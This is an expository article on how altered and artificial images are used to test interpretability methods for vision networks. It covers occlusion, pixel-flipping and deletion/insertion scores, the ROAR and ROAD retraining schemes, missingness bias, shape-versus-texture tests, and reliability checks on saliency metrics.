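# Choosing Test Perturbations and Stimuli to Evaluate Interpretability Methods for Vision Networks

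## What altered and artificial images are used to show

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category in a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of numerical settings learned from labelled photographs. These photographs often come from ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories, or classes. Given a photograph of a dog, such a network might return 0.9 for "dog" and spread the other 0.1 over the remaining categories, since a final step usually makes the scores add up to one. Training produces the rule that turns pixels into scores, so nobody writes it down, and people can learn almost nothing about it by reading the settings one by one.

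Researchers therefore investigate the rule by altering photographs or creating artificial images. A defined change to an existing image, such as covering part of it, blurring it or adding noise, is a *perturbation*. Any image, natural or artificial, that researchers show to a network or a person as a test is a *stimulus*. The fixed set of perturbations or stimuli behind a conclusion is the *test suite*, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from differences between test suites.

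### Units, and three kinds of explanation

A vision network computes layers of intermediate results between the pixels and the scores. A convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, slides small filters across the image, and the output of each filter forms one channel. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and computes with the tokens. A *unit* is a single neuron or channel in either kind of network, and its activation is the value it takes for a given image.

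Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One unit in its last convolutional layer had high activations on airplanes, although the training labels did not include airplanes as objects. They also switched units off by forcing their output to zero. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% when they switched off four of that layer's 512 units. Those four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. With 20 units off, accuracy on this task fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed.

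Interpretability methods try to present such facts, or facts about single decisions, in a form people can use. Three kinds of output matter here.

A *heatmap*, or attribution map, gives each pixel or region a score for how much it contributed to the network's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution relative to a comparison image, called the baseline, such as an all-black picture. For a network *F*, an image *x* and a baseline *x′*, the attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input value. In the paper's own method, integrated gradients, these numbers add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), the difference between the network's scores for the two images. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes a cruder method that moves a grey patch over the image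 and records the score at each position. Perturbations are therefore used both within some interpretability methods and in tests of those methods.

A *feature visualization* is an image optimized to activate a chosen unit strongly. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that these images tend to look unrealistic and can be hard to interpret. Researchers therefore often show them beside the photographs that activate the same unit most.

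The last kind is a *verbal description* of a unit, such as "airplane". Bau and colleagues chose descriptions by measuring overlap. They marked the areas where a unit's activation was in its top 1%, had a separate vision model mark the areas showing each of 1,825 concepts, and named the unit after the best-matching concept. Even the best match can be loose. For the airplane unit, the overlap was 9.0% of the total area covered by either marking. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) surveys later methods, which allow combinations such as "cat OR dog" or use language models to write freer descriptions. One of them, MAIA, generates and edits its own test images.

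Heatmaps show where the evidence for a decision is in an image, but not what about that region matters. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) found that this limits their practical use. In tests with users, heatmaps were enough to expose a network's biases in simple cases but helped little in complex ones. Feature visualizations and verbal descriptions are attempts to show what matters in the region.

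### Two questions, one set of pictures

An altered photograph can provide evidence about what a network relies on, or about whether an interpretability method's heatmap or description shows this correctly. The second property is called *faithfulness*. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, whether or not it looks plausible to people.

How plausible a heatmap looks is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In a well-known demonstration that Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues retell, researchers trained a classifier on images of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. The classifier then labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, and the heatmap highlighted the snow. A heatmap highlighting the animal's face would have looked more sensible but would have been wrong. It is therefore risky to grade heatmaps by how much of their weight falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object.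 Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which their method also highlighted the leaf. This could be an error, or the leaf could have helped the network identify the butterfly.

In the husky experiment, one can tell whether an explanation is right because the researchers planted the snow as a cue. Ordinary networks have no planted cue to check against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that there is no ground truth, and that anyone who already knew which pixels mattered would not need a method to estimate it. The usual workaround is the deletion test, which covers the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and checks whether the score falls. This works only if the fall reliably reflects what the network relied on in the original photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded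 that no empirical test they could think of would distinguish between side effects of altering the image, faults in the network and faults in the attribution method.

### A grey square over a dog's head

Suppose that a classifier gives a photograph of a dog on a lawn a "dog" score of 0.9. A researcher paints a grey square over the head and runs the network again, and the score falls to 0.3. The head may well have supplied most of the evidence for "dog", but the edit also added a grey square, which could itself have lowered the score.

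The square may lower the network's score simply because it makes the image *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on. A network that is accurate on ordinary photographs may not be accurate on such an image. Sundararajan and colleagues note that scores may drop because the network "has never seen anything like it in training". Hooker and colleagues showed how large the effect can be. They took a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 76.68% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks of the same design, trained from scratch on pictures with 90% of the pixels replaced, reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

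The square may also count as evidence for another class, since many objects have straight edges and right-angled corners. Because the scores add up to one, if that class's score rises, the total for the other classes, including "dog", must fall. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) describe this distortion, which they call missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches in a photograph of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the pattern of the patches. Across many images, the network's predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze and carton.

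Several further tests help to distinguish between lost information, strangeness and false evidence. The easiest is to move the square. If the score for "dog" stays near 0.9 with the same square on the lawn, the square itself has little effect, and it is much more likely that covering the head caused the original drop. If the score falls to 0.35 there too, the head contributed little to the drop. Jain and colleagues ran a version of this test on a large scale, and their ResNet-50's predictions soon changed even when they removed the least relevant regions first.

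Where the missing 0.6 went can help explain the drop. If it went to "wolf" and "sheep", that would be consistent with the network relying on a four-legged body on grass. A jump in "crossword puzzle" suggests that the network responded to the square's outline. A thin spread over hundreds of unrelated classes suggests that the image was unfamiliar to the network, though this is the least secure of the three inferences. Once Jain and colleagues had covered a quarter of the image, the ResNet-50's predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to its original ones.

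The researcher can also change the colour or shape of the cover. A drop caused by the missing head should persist under any cover that hides the head. But every cover also adds cues of its own. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a prairie grouse is often classified as a black grouse under black masking. It also reports that networks trained on images with grey erased patches tolerate grey covers very well, so a cover that is harmless for one network may not be for another.

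Retraining does the most to make altered images familiar to the network. If a network trained on many partly covered images still fails to recognise a dog when the head is hidden, but not when the lawn is, the most likely explanation is lost information. But the retrained network is a different network, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out that informative pixels the original network ignored stay in the picture, and that a retrained network can learn to use them, which keeps accuracy high and makes a good heatmap score badly.

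With a vision transformer, a researcher can avoid using the square by dropping the tokens for the head and putting nothing in their place. When Jain and colleagues did so, the network kept its original prediction far longer or moved to a related class. Using a transformer without dropping the tokens does not secure this benefit. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) painted irrelevant patches of a brain scan black, and a transformer that had correctly classified the scan as "tumor" changed its prediction to "healthy", even though the tumor was still visible.

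### Reliance and preference

The grey square removes a region. Other tests remove a *cue*, a kind of visual information that can identify an object, such as shape, texture or colour. Reliance on a cue is easy to confuse with preference for one. *Reliance* is how much a network's performance depends on a cue or an image region, and researchers estimate it by removing the cue or region and measuring the drop in accuracy. *Preference* is which of two conflicting cues the network's answer follows, for example when an image has the shape of one class and the texture of another.

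Tests that remove a cue and tests that put cues in conflict can give opposite answers about whether a network relies more on shape or texture. A hypothetical network sorts photographs into six animals, three with fur (cats, dogs and bears) and three with scales (snakes, lizards and crocodiles). It first uses texture to decide between fur and scales, then uses shape to choose among the three remaining animals. If there is no texture, it uses the outline alone. It classifies every ordinary photograph correctly. When the texture is blurred away, it is still right 90 times in 100, but when the shapes are scrambled, it can only guess among three animals and is right about 33 times in 100. By this measure, it relies far more on shape. But when a cat's outline is filled with scales, the network always picks one of the scaly animals, because it follows texture wherever the cues conflict.

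Geirhos and colleagues (2019) found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to follow texture when an image's texture and shape indicated different classes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much networks rely on each cue. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed texture away, and 83% after the images were cut into a 3 × 3 grid and the tiles shuffled, which breaks up overall shape. It kept only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts. They argue that a cue may win a conflict because it is conspicuous, even if ordinary recognition does not depend on it. The figures depend on training as well as network design, since a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% with the 6 × 6 grid.

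### The choices inside every test

Any such number depends on choices researchers make before running the network. The most basic choice is what to change, and an operation usually changes more than its name suggests. Shuffling tiles is supposed to remove shape, but Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that it also creates new edges at the joins and mixes the object with the background. They warped the images smoothly instead.

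Choosing how strongly to alter a cue is hard because blurring and warping have no common unit of strength. A larger loss of accuracy may mean that a network relies more on the cue, or only that the operation was more destructive. Jiang and colleagues compared blurs and warps that caused similar reductions in how well a fixed set of simple image measurements could distinguish the categories. All five of their convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape. Burgert and colleagues had concluded the reverse, but the two studies also removed shape with different operations, so the reversal cannot be attributed entirely to matching strength.

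A test that removes pixels also needs a *replacement value* to put in their place, such as black, the mean colour, blur or noise. The grey square shows why the choice of value matters.

Burgert and colleagues drew most of their test images from the photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. These are clean stimuli, but results from them may be less informative about hard images. Verbal descriptions of a unit are usually based on the images that activate it most. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) objects that this does not establish whether the unit encodes the proposed concept at all.

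The last choice, how to score the answers, is the easiest to overlook. Cue-conflict studies commonly count the answers that match either the shape or the texture, and report the share that match the shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, observe that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same result as one with 80% and 20%. The list of permitted answers also affects the result. If a network's top three classes are rabbit, cat and dog, and the scorer allows only cat and dog, the scorer records "cat". Kim and colleagues tested a range of convolutional networks on the standard conflict images and found average accuracies of 4% for shape and 21% for texture with all classes allowed, and 20% and 30% with the restricted list. On those averages, shape's share for the same networks rises from about one in six to two in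 five. Some scoring choices make little difference. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer only if its score exceeded 0.5, and got nearly identical results by taking the top class.

The choice of pictures also affects how well a test can judge descriptions of units. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) hold that a good description should tell a person which inputs activate a unit strongly and which do not. They imagine a unit that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score is the share of activating pictures that fit the description, "animal" and "pet" both get a perfect 1. If it is the share of fitting pictures that activate the unit, "dog" and "pet" both get a 1. Only a measure that penalizes both kinds of error, such as the overlap between fitting and activating pictures divided by their union,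 ranks "pet" above both alternatives. Without the bear, monkey and flamingo, however, "animal" and "pet" would tie on all three measures.

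## Deleting pixels to test heatmaps, 2013 to 2022

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs to test whether a convolutional network trained on ImageNet recognised the object or relied only on its surroundings. At each position they recorded the score for the correct class, the predicted class, and the activation of one channel in the last convolutional layer. This grey-patch method, mentioned earlier, is usually called *occlusion*.

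In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the score for "pomeranian" dropped sharply when a square covered the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still in view. In a photograph of a car with writing on it, the most active channel responded to the writing, but the class score was most sensitive to covering the wheel. The classifier combines many channels, so the most active one may not show what the decision relies on.

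Zeiler and Fergus also used the square to check their own interpretability method, which projects a channel's activation back into the picture to show what caused it. When the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, the channel's activation fell strongly, and they took this to confirm that the projections were genuine. They showed the effect on three photographs, with one colour of square. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a variant by Zhou and colleagues that uses a patch of random pixels instead.

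Three photographs are enough to show how occlusion works, but deciding which of several heatmap methods is best requires a score that researchers can average over thousands of images.

### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed such a score. They built on a test by Bach and colleagues that flipped pixels in two-tone images, and extended it to colour photographs. The procedure, often called *pixel flipping*, has five steps:

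1. Rank the pixels or regions of the image from the highest heatmap value to the lowest.
2. Run the network on the intact image and record its score for the class it predicts.
3. Put a replacement value in the top-ranked region, run the network again and record the new score.
4. Do the same with the next region, leaving the earlier replacements in place, until a set number of regions has gone.
5. Plot the scores against the number of regions replaced, and compute an area from the curve.

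A heatmap that has found what the network relies on should make the score fall early. In the simplest version, which *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) sets out, each step changes a single pixel. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels would then need 50,176 runs of the network, so researchers usually change many pixels at each step or stop early. Samek and colleagues did both. They replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. Their measure is the area *over* the curve:

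AOPC = 1/(*L* + 1) × the average over all images of Σ [*f*(*x*⁽⁰⁾) − *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾)], for *k* from 0 to *L*

Here *x*⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after *k* replacements, *f* is the score and *L* is the number of steps. A larger value is better.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the versions that most later papers call deletion and insertion. The deletion test sets the next *N* pixels in the ranking to black at each step until the whole picture is black, then takes the area under the score curve, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels in ranked order. The score should rise early, so a larger area is better.

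Suppose that a photograph has only four patches and that the network gives the intact picture a score of 0.9. One heatmap's order produces the scores 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as the patches go. Another heatmap ranks the patches differently and produces 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To get the normalized area, halve the first and last scores, add the three in between and divide by the number of steps:

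- first heatmap: (0.45 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.30
- second heatmap: (0.45 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.55

The first heatmap does better. It also does better on the measure used by Samek and colleagues, scoring 0.56 to the second's 0.36. Both curves start and end at the same scores, because the intact picture and the fully covered picture are the same for both heatmaps, so only the order in which the patches are covered affects the result. A heatmap that gives one patch nearly all the credit therefore scores the same as one that spreads the credit almost evenly, provided they rank the patches in the same order.

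### The case for deletion

Before these tests, researchers often judged heatmaps by eye or by their overlap with hand-drawn boxes. Petsiuk and colleagues object that boxes penalize a correct heatmap when the network relies on the background, as with the husky in the snow. Samek and colleagues point out that a heatmap covering a whole handwritten "3" looks sensible but explains little, because the missing strokes on the left distinguish a 3 from an 8.

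A deletion test needs no bounding boxes. It doesn't need the correct label either, since it can follow whatever class the network predicts. Petsiuk and colleagues call their scores causal metrics because the researcher intervenes on the input and observes how the network responds.

Both papers used the tests to argue for a heatmap method. Samek and colleagues favoured layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels so that the total stays the same. On 5,040 images from each of three data sets, it had a larger area over the curve than either rival. One rival was a sensitivity heatmap, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score. Whether this heatmap beat a random ranking depended on the photographs, even though the network was the same. It did worse than random on photographs from the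 SUN397 collection but better on photographs from MIT Places, at least over the first steps. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 photographs differed too much from the network's training images, which were from MIT Places.

Petsiuk and colleagues favoured their own method, RISE, which covers random parts of an image thousands of times and gives high values to pixels that were visible when the network's score was high. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. Grad-CAM, a popular method that combines channel activations with gradients, scored 0.123 and 0.677. These differences are fairly small, and RISE may have an advantage in the deletion test, since both darken pixels.

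They acknowledged that choosing a replacement value is difficult. If pixels reappear on a plain canvas and the visible region is oval, the network may classify the image as a balloon. A blurred canvas has fewer sharp edges, so they used blur for insertion. They rejected blur for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, and they write that deletion aims to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. But a black region can fool a classifier either by removing evidence or by adding misleading evidence, and both improve the deletion score.

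### When deletion and insertion disagree

The two tests can also rank heatmaps differently for reasons unrelated to artefacts. For example, a network might give "dog" a score of 0.9 if either patch A or patch B is visible, and 0.1 if neither is. One heatmap ranks the image's four patches A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, D, B. The insertion test rewards finding enough evidence quickly, and both heatmaps get an area of 0.80 because inserting A alone raises the score to 0.9. In the deletion test, where a lower area is better, the score stays at 0.9 until both A and B are removed. The first heatmap therefore gets 0.40 and the second 0.80, because this test rewards finding all the evidence early.

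The insertion and deletion tests also rank methods differently in published results. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports scores for several methods on ImageNet. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, against 0.28 for DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a reference image back through the network. DeepLIFT had the best deletion score, where lower is better, with 0.014 against 0.044 for RISE.

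*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that this kind of split arises because deletion favours sharp heatmaps, while insertion favours spread-out ones that also bring in secondary evidence from around the object. In its experiments with the network MobileNetV2, making the same method's heatmaps coarser improved insertion, and making them sharper improved deletion. The paper prefers deletion because the early steps stay close to the original photograph, whereas insertion from a black picture starts far from it.

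But even in a deletion test, the images are soon out of distribution, which is the main objection to this family of tests. Researchers proposed several fixes between 2018 and 2022.

### Retraining on the deleted images

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which makes the altered images familiar to the network being tested by training it on them. They compute a heatmap for every training and test image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered training images. If the heatmaps are good, the new network should do badly, because the useful pixels are missing from its training images as well as its test images.

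They first tested the idea on artificial data, where they knew that only four of the 16 numbers in each example carried information about the label. They deleted the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the numbers were gone and only the informative ones remained.

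The full experiment covered three image collections, 18 ways of making heatmaps and five levels of deletion, from 10% to 90%. For comparison, it included a reverse test that kept the highest-ranked pixels and deleted the rest. The two tests together required 540 altered data sets, with five networks trained on each, for a total of 2,700 networks.

Three established methods, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back), did worse than deleting pixels at random, at every level and on all three collections. They also did no better than an edge-detection filter that does not use the network. All three had appeared to work when tested without retraining.

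SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of several noisy copies of an image, did not help. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the values before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the improvement, but they noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

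This difference may account for part of the result. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a new network can often infer a scattered missing pixel from the ones around it. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a small experiment consistent with this. Its method did slightly worse on ROAR than two rivals with smoother heatmaps, and smoothing its heatmaps closed the gap. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so some of the improvement probably came from deleting regions more thoroughly.

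### Why retraining tests a different network

ROAR's more basic problem, noted earlier, is that the retrained network can use pixels that the original ignored. Suppose a network recognises ships entirely by their hulls, and a heatmap correctly highlights the hulls. A new network trained without the hulls can learn that grey water usually indicates a ship, and ROAR then gives the heatmap a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the *data set*.

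Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it does not drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have contained the same information. They expected to detect this redundancy by testing several levels of deletion, since accuracy should fall suddenly once the last copy of the information is deleted. This works when a heatmap eventually ranks all the copies highly. It does not help with the ship example, because a heatmap that is faithful to the original network need not rank the water highly at all.

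They also recognised the problem for models that explicitly ignore some of their inputs, and recommended masking those inputs before retraining so that the new model cannot use them. But nobody has a list of the inputs that an ordinary image classifier ignores.

### How the outline reveals the class

Retraining creates a second problem. Rong, Leemann and colleagues illustrate it in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) with a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heatmap highlights the object, and the test replaces the object with a patch of flat colour. The patch is on the same side as the object was, so a retrained network can use its position to answer correctly every time.

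The same can happen with ordinary classes. If a heatmap highlights a bird, deleting the highest-ranked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. Rong and colleagues measured how well the class can be predicted from such holes on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on only the *masks*, black-and-white pictures that mark which pixels a heatmap selected. It reached almost 80% accuracy in the best case, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

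They describe the leak with *mutual information*, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *x′* the picture after the deleted pixels have been filled in. Then:

*I*(*x′*; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x′* | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x′*)

The left side is the total information about the class in the filled picture, which limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels provide once the mask is known, and this is what the test should measure. The second is the information leaked by the mask itself. The third is the information the mask would add to the filled picture. If the filling is a flat colour, anyone can read the mask off the picture, so the third term is zero and the leak counts in full. If the filling hides the mask well, the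 second and third terms nearly cancel out.

They therefore fill the missing pixels less visibly. They set each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve all the equations together. They then add a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averaging. A small network trained to spot filled pixels was almost never wrong with the flat colour, but made many more mistakes with this *noisy linear* filling.

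To see whether the noisy linear filling made the test more consistent, they compared deleting the highest-ranked pixels first with deleting the lowest-ranked first. In the second case, a good heatmap should keep accuracy high. Both orders should give similar rankings of heatmap methods. With the flat colour and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders across eight methods was −0.01, which is essentially no agreement. With the noisy linear filling, it was 0.61.

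The leak explains how a method can do well in one deletion order and badly in the other. A revealing outline keeps accuracy high in both orders, but high accuracy counts against a method when the top-ranked pixels are deleted first and in its favour when they are deleted last. With the flat colour, integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad ranked worst of four related methods in the first order and best in the second. This method also produced the mask-only result of almost 80%. With the new filling, it ranked best in both orders.

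The better filling also made retraining less necessary. When the top-ranked pixels were deleted first, the rankings of heatmap methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.15 under the flat colour and 0.84 under the noisy linear filling. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called their test ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one heatmap method, while ROAR took 3,903 seconds on the same hardware. ROAD also tests the original network, which avoids the ship problem.

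A filling that blends in with its surroundings also preserves some of the information that the test is supposed to remove. Petsiuk and colleagues had anticipated this problem when they rejected blur for deletion. Agreement between two versions of a test also does not prove that either version is right.

### Separating lost information from artefacts

In *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2022) accepted that any perturbation would cause some artefacts and tried to estimate the size of their effect. They used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, without retraining, and deleted pixels by replacing them with a strong blur.

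Each heatmap method has two accuracy curves, one from deleting pixels starting with those it ranks most important, and the other starting with the least important. The area above the first curve is *F* and the area above the second is *U*. Each area is the accuracy lost through missing information plus the accuracy lost through artefacts. If the heatmap is good, deleting the least important pixels removes little information, so most of *U* must come from artefacts. Even if the heatmap is poor, the artefact part of *U* cannot be larger than *U*.

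It would be convenient to take *U* as the limit for artefacts in *F* as well. But the most important pixels often form a compact blob, while the least important ones are scattered over the background, and the two patterns may disturb the network to different degrees. To estimate this difference, Brocki and Chung delete pixels from each photograph using the heatmap of *another* photograph, shifted sideways and up or down by a random distance. This borrowed heatmap contains no information about what matters in the picture. Its "most important" and "least important" pixels should therefore carry about the same amount of information on average, and any difference between the two new areas, *F*ˢ and *U*ˢ, should come from artefacts. The limit for artefacts in *F* becomes:

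δ = *U* + *F*ˢ − *U*ˢ

Suppose *F* is 10, *U* is 3, *F*ˢ is 6 and *U*ˢ is 5. Artefacts then account for at most 3 + 6 − 5 = 4 of the 10, and lost information accounts for between 6 and 10. If another method's interval is 2 to 5, the first method is better even in the worst case.

Brocki and Chung applied this to four methods, and the intervals were narrow enough to rank them. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and squared SmoothGrad all beat a random ranking. SmoothGrad did best with up to 20% of the pixels blurred, and tied for best with squared SmoothGrad at 40%.

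The calculation assumes that a borrowed mask causes the same artefacts as the photograph's own mask, which is hard to check. A dog-shaped blur exactly over a dog may affect a network differently from the same blur half over a lawn. The method also assumes that the two losses simply add together, but an artefact may mislead a network more easily when some of the real evidence is missing.

Put side by side, the repairs give very different accounts of SmoothGrad:

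| Test | Replacement value | Network tested | Images | How SmoothGrad did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues | mean colour | retrained | ImageNet, Food-101, Birdsnap | worse than random |
| Rong and colleagues, flat filling | mean colour | retrained | CIFAR-10 | last of four or first of four, depending on the order of deletion |
| Rong and colleagues, noisy linear filling | weighted average of neighbours | retrained | CIFAR-10 | first of four in both orders |
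| Brocki and Chung | blur | original | ImageNet | first of four with up to 20% of pixels blurred |

The reversal between the top and bottom rows is the most striking because both used a ResNet-50 and ImageNet. The rows differ in the replacement value and in whether the original network or a new one was tested, so either difference could explain the reversal. SmoothGrad may find pixels that the original ResNet-50 relies on but a new one does not need.

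### Missingness bias, and leaving patches out

The missingness bias that Jain and colleagues found shows that black is not a neutral cover for deleted pixels. In one example, a network classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle after parts of the image were blacked out. Some researchers had regarded black as neutral because its pixel value is zero, and zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. That reasoning holds for a very simple model, but real networks add constants at each layer, and the border between a black patch and the rest of the picture is a strong edge. A convolutional network also cannot skip the black patches, so it processes them as if they were part of the scene.

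The bias affects heatmap methods as well as tests of them. LIME, for example, covers many different combinations of patches in an image and fits a simple model to the network's scores to give each patch a weight. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on a ResNet-50 with eight different covering colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The patches agreed little more than random selections would have, so the heatmaps depended largely on the covering colour.

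They then checked the deletion test itself by including explanations that should fail it. For each network they used four sets of rankings: LIME's for that network, LIME's for a separately trained network of the same design, LIME's for a network of a different design, and random ones. A working test should put the network's own explanations first and the random ones at or near the bottom. On the ResNet-50, blacking out patches in any of the four orders changed the network's predictions at about the same rate, because the black patches did so much damage that their location hardly mattered.

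Dropping tokens from a vision transformer avoids this, since it adds no black square or edge and requires no choice of colour. This works because each token encodes its patch's position, so the remaining tokens keep their places. Jain and colleagues ran the four-way comparison on a transformer this way. Its own explanations did best, those from its separately trained twin came second, and the random and ResNet-50 explanations changed few predictions.

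An incomplete set of tokens could also be unfamiliar to the transformer, so both kinds of network were retrained with half of the patches missing. The ResNet-50 became far more stable when patches were removed, while the transformer behaved much as before, which suggests that missing tokens had not disrupted it before retraining. Dropping tokens removes whole patches, here 16 × 16 pixels, so it cannot test the fine detail of a heatmap. It also cannot be used on convolutional networks, which most of the results in this section are about.

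### Whether the scores are consistent

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues evaluated the tests as a psychologist might evaluate a new questionnaire. Without a known correct heatmap, researchers cannot check directly whether a deletion score is *valid*, meaning that it measures what it should, but they can check whether it is *reliable*, meaning that it gives consistent results. An unreliable measure cannot be valid, although a reliable one may still be wrong.

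They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where it reached 86% accuracy, and made heatmaps with four methods. As a control, they added an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network. They scored the heatmaps on all 10,000 test images by deleting one pixel at a time, up to 100 pixels, or about a tenth of the image.

Their main question was whether a test ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They measured this with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

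α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give an alpha of 1 and random rankings give 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value that Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, for deleting the highest-ranked pixels first and replacing them with the mean colour. Part of that agreement came from the edge detector, which usually ranked near the bottom, and without it alpha was 0.37. With random colours in place of the mean, alpha was 0.13.

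Published comparisons can easily hide this. With 10,000 images, the average score for each method is very precise, and the methods look clearly separated. But the average is a poor guide to which heatmap is most faithful for a single image. This matters to someone deciding whether to trust one heatmap of one medical scan.

Variants of the test also ranked the methods differently. The top method depended on whether the deleted pixels were replaced with the mean colour or with random colours. Deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first almost reversed the order of the methods, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition now doing best. An edge detector doesn't use the network at all, so its score must have come from something other than faithfulness to the network.

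Tomsett and colleagues found two likely reasons. An edge detector gives its lowest values to large areas of even colour, such as a blue sky, and painting over part of such an area with the mean colour removes very little. Painting over an outline with the mean colour doesn't fully remove it either, because the painted pixels still form a line. Random colours break up outlines better, and with them the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition improved when the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first.

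The other reason applies to heatmaps that give negative values to pixels that count against the predicted class. The lowest-ranked pixels in these heatmaps are the most negative, so deleting them should raise the score. But for 59% of the images, the network was already more than 99% confident, so the score could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, these heatmaps again did better than random.

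A third measure changes one pixel at a time, restoring it before changing the next, and correlates each pixel's heatmap value with the resulting fall in the network's score. For individual images, this measure's correlation with the deletion score ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the heatmap method, which is much too low for two tests of the same property.

Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network on one collection of tiny images. They present their findings only as proof that such scores *can* be unreliable, and they recommend that others repeat the checks on their own networks and data. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adopted two of the checks for this purpose. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) instead proposes raising alpha by changing how networks are trained. That could make the scores more dependable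 for networks trained in the new way, but it would not settle what the scores mean for a network already in use.

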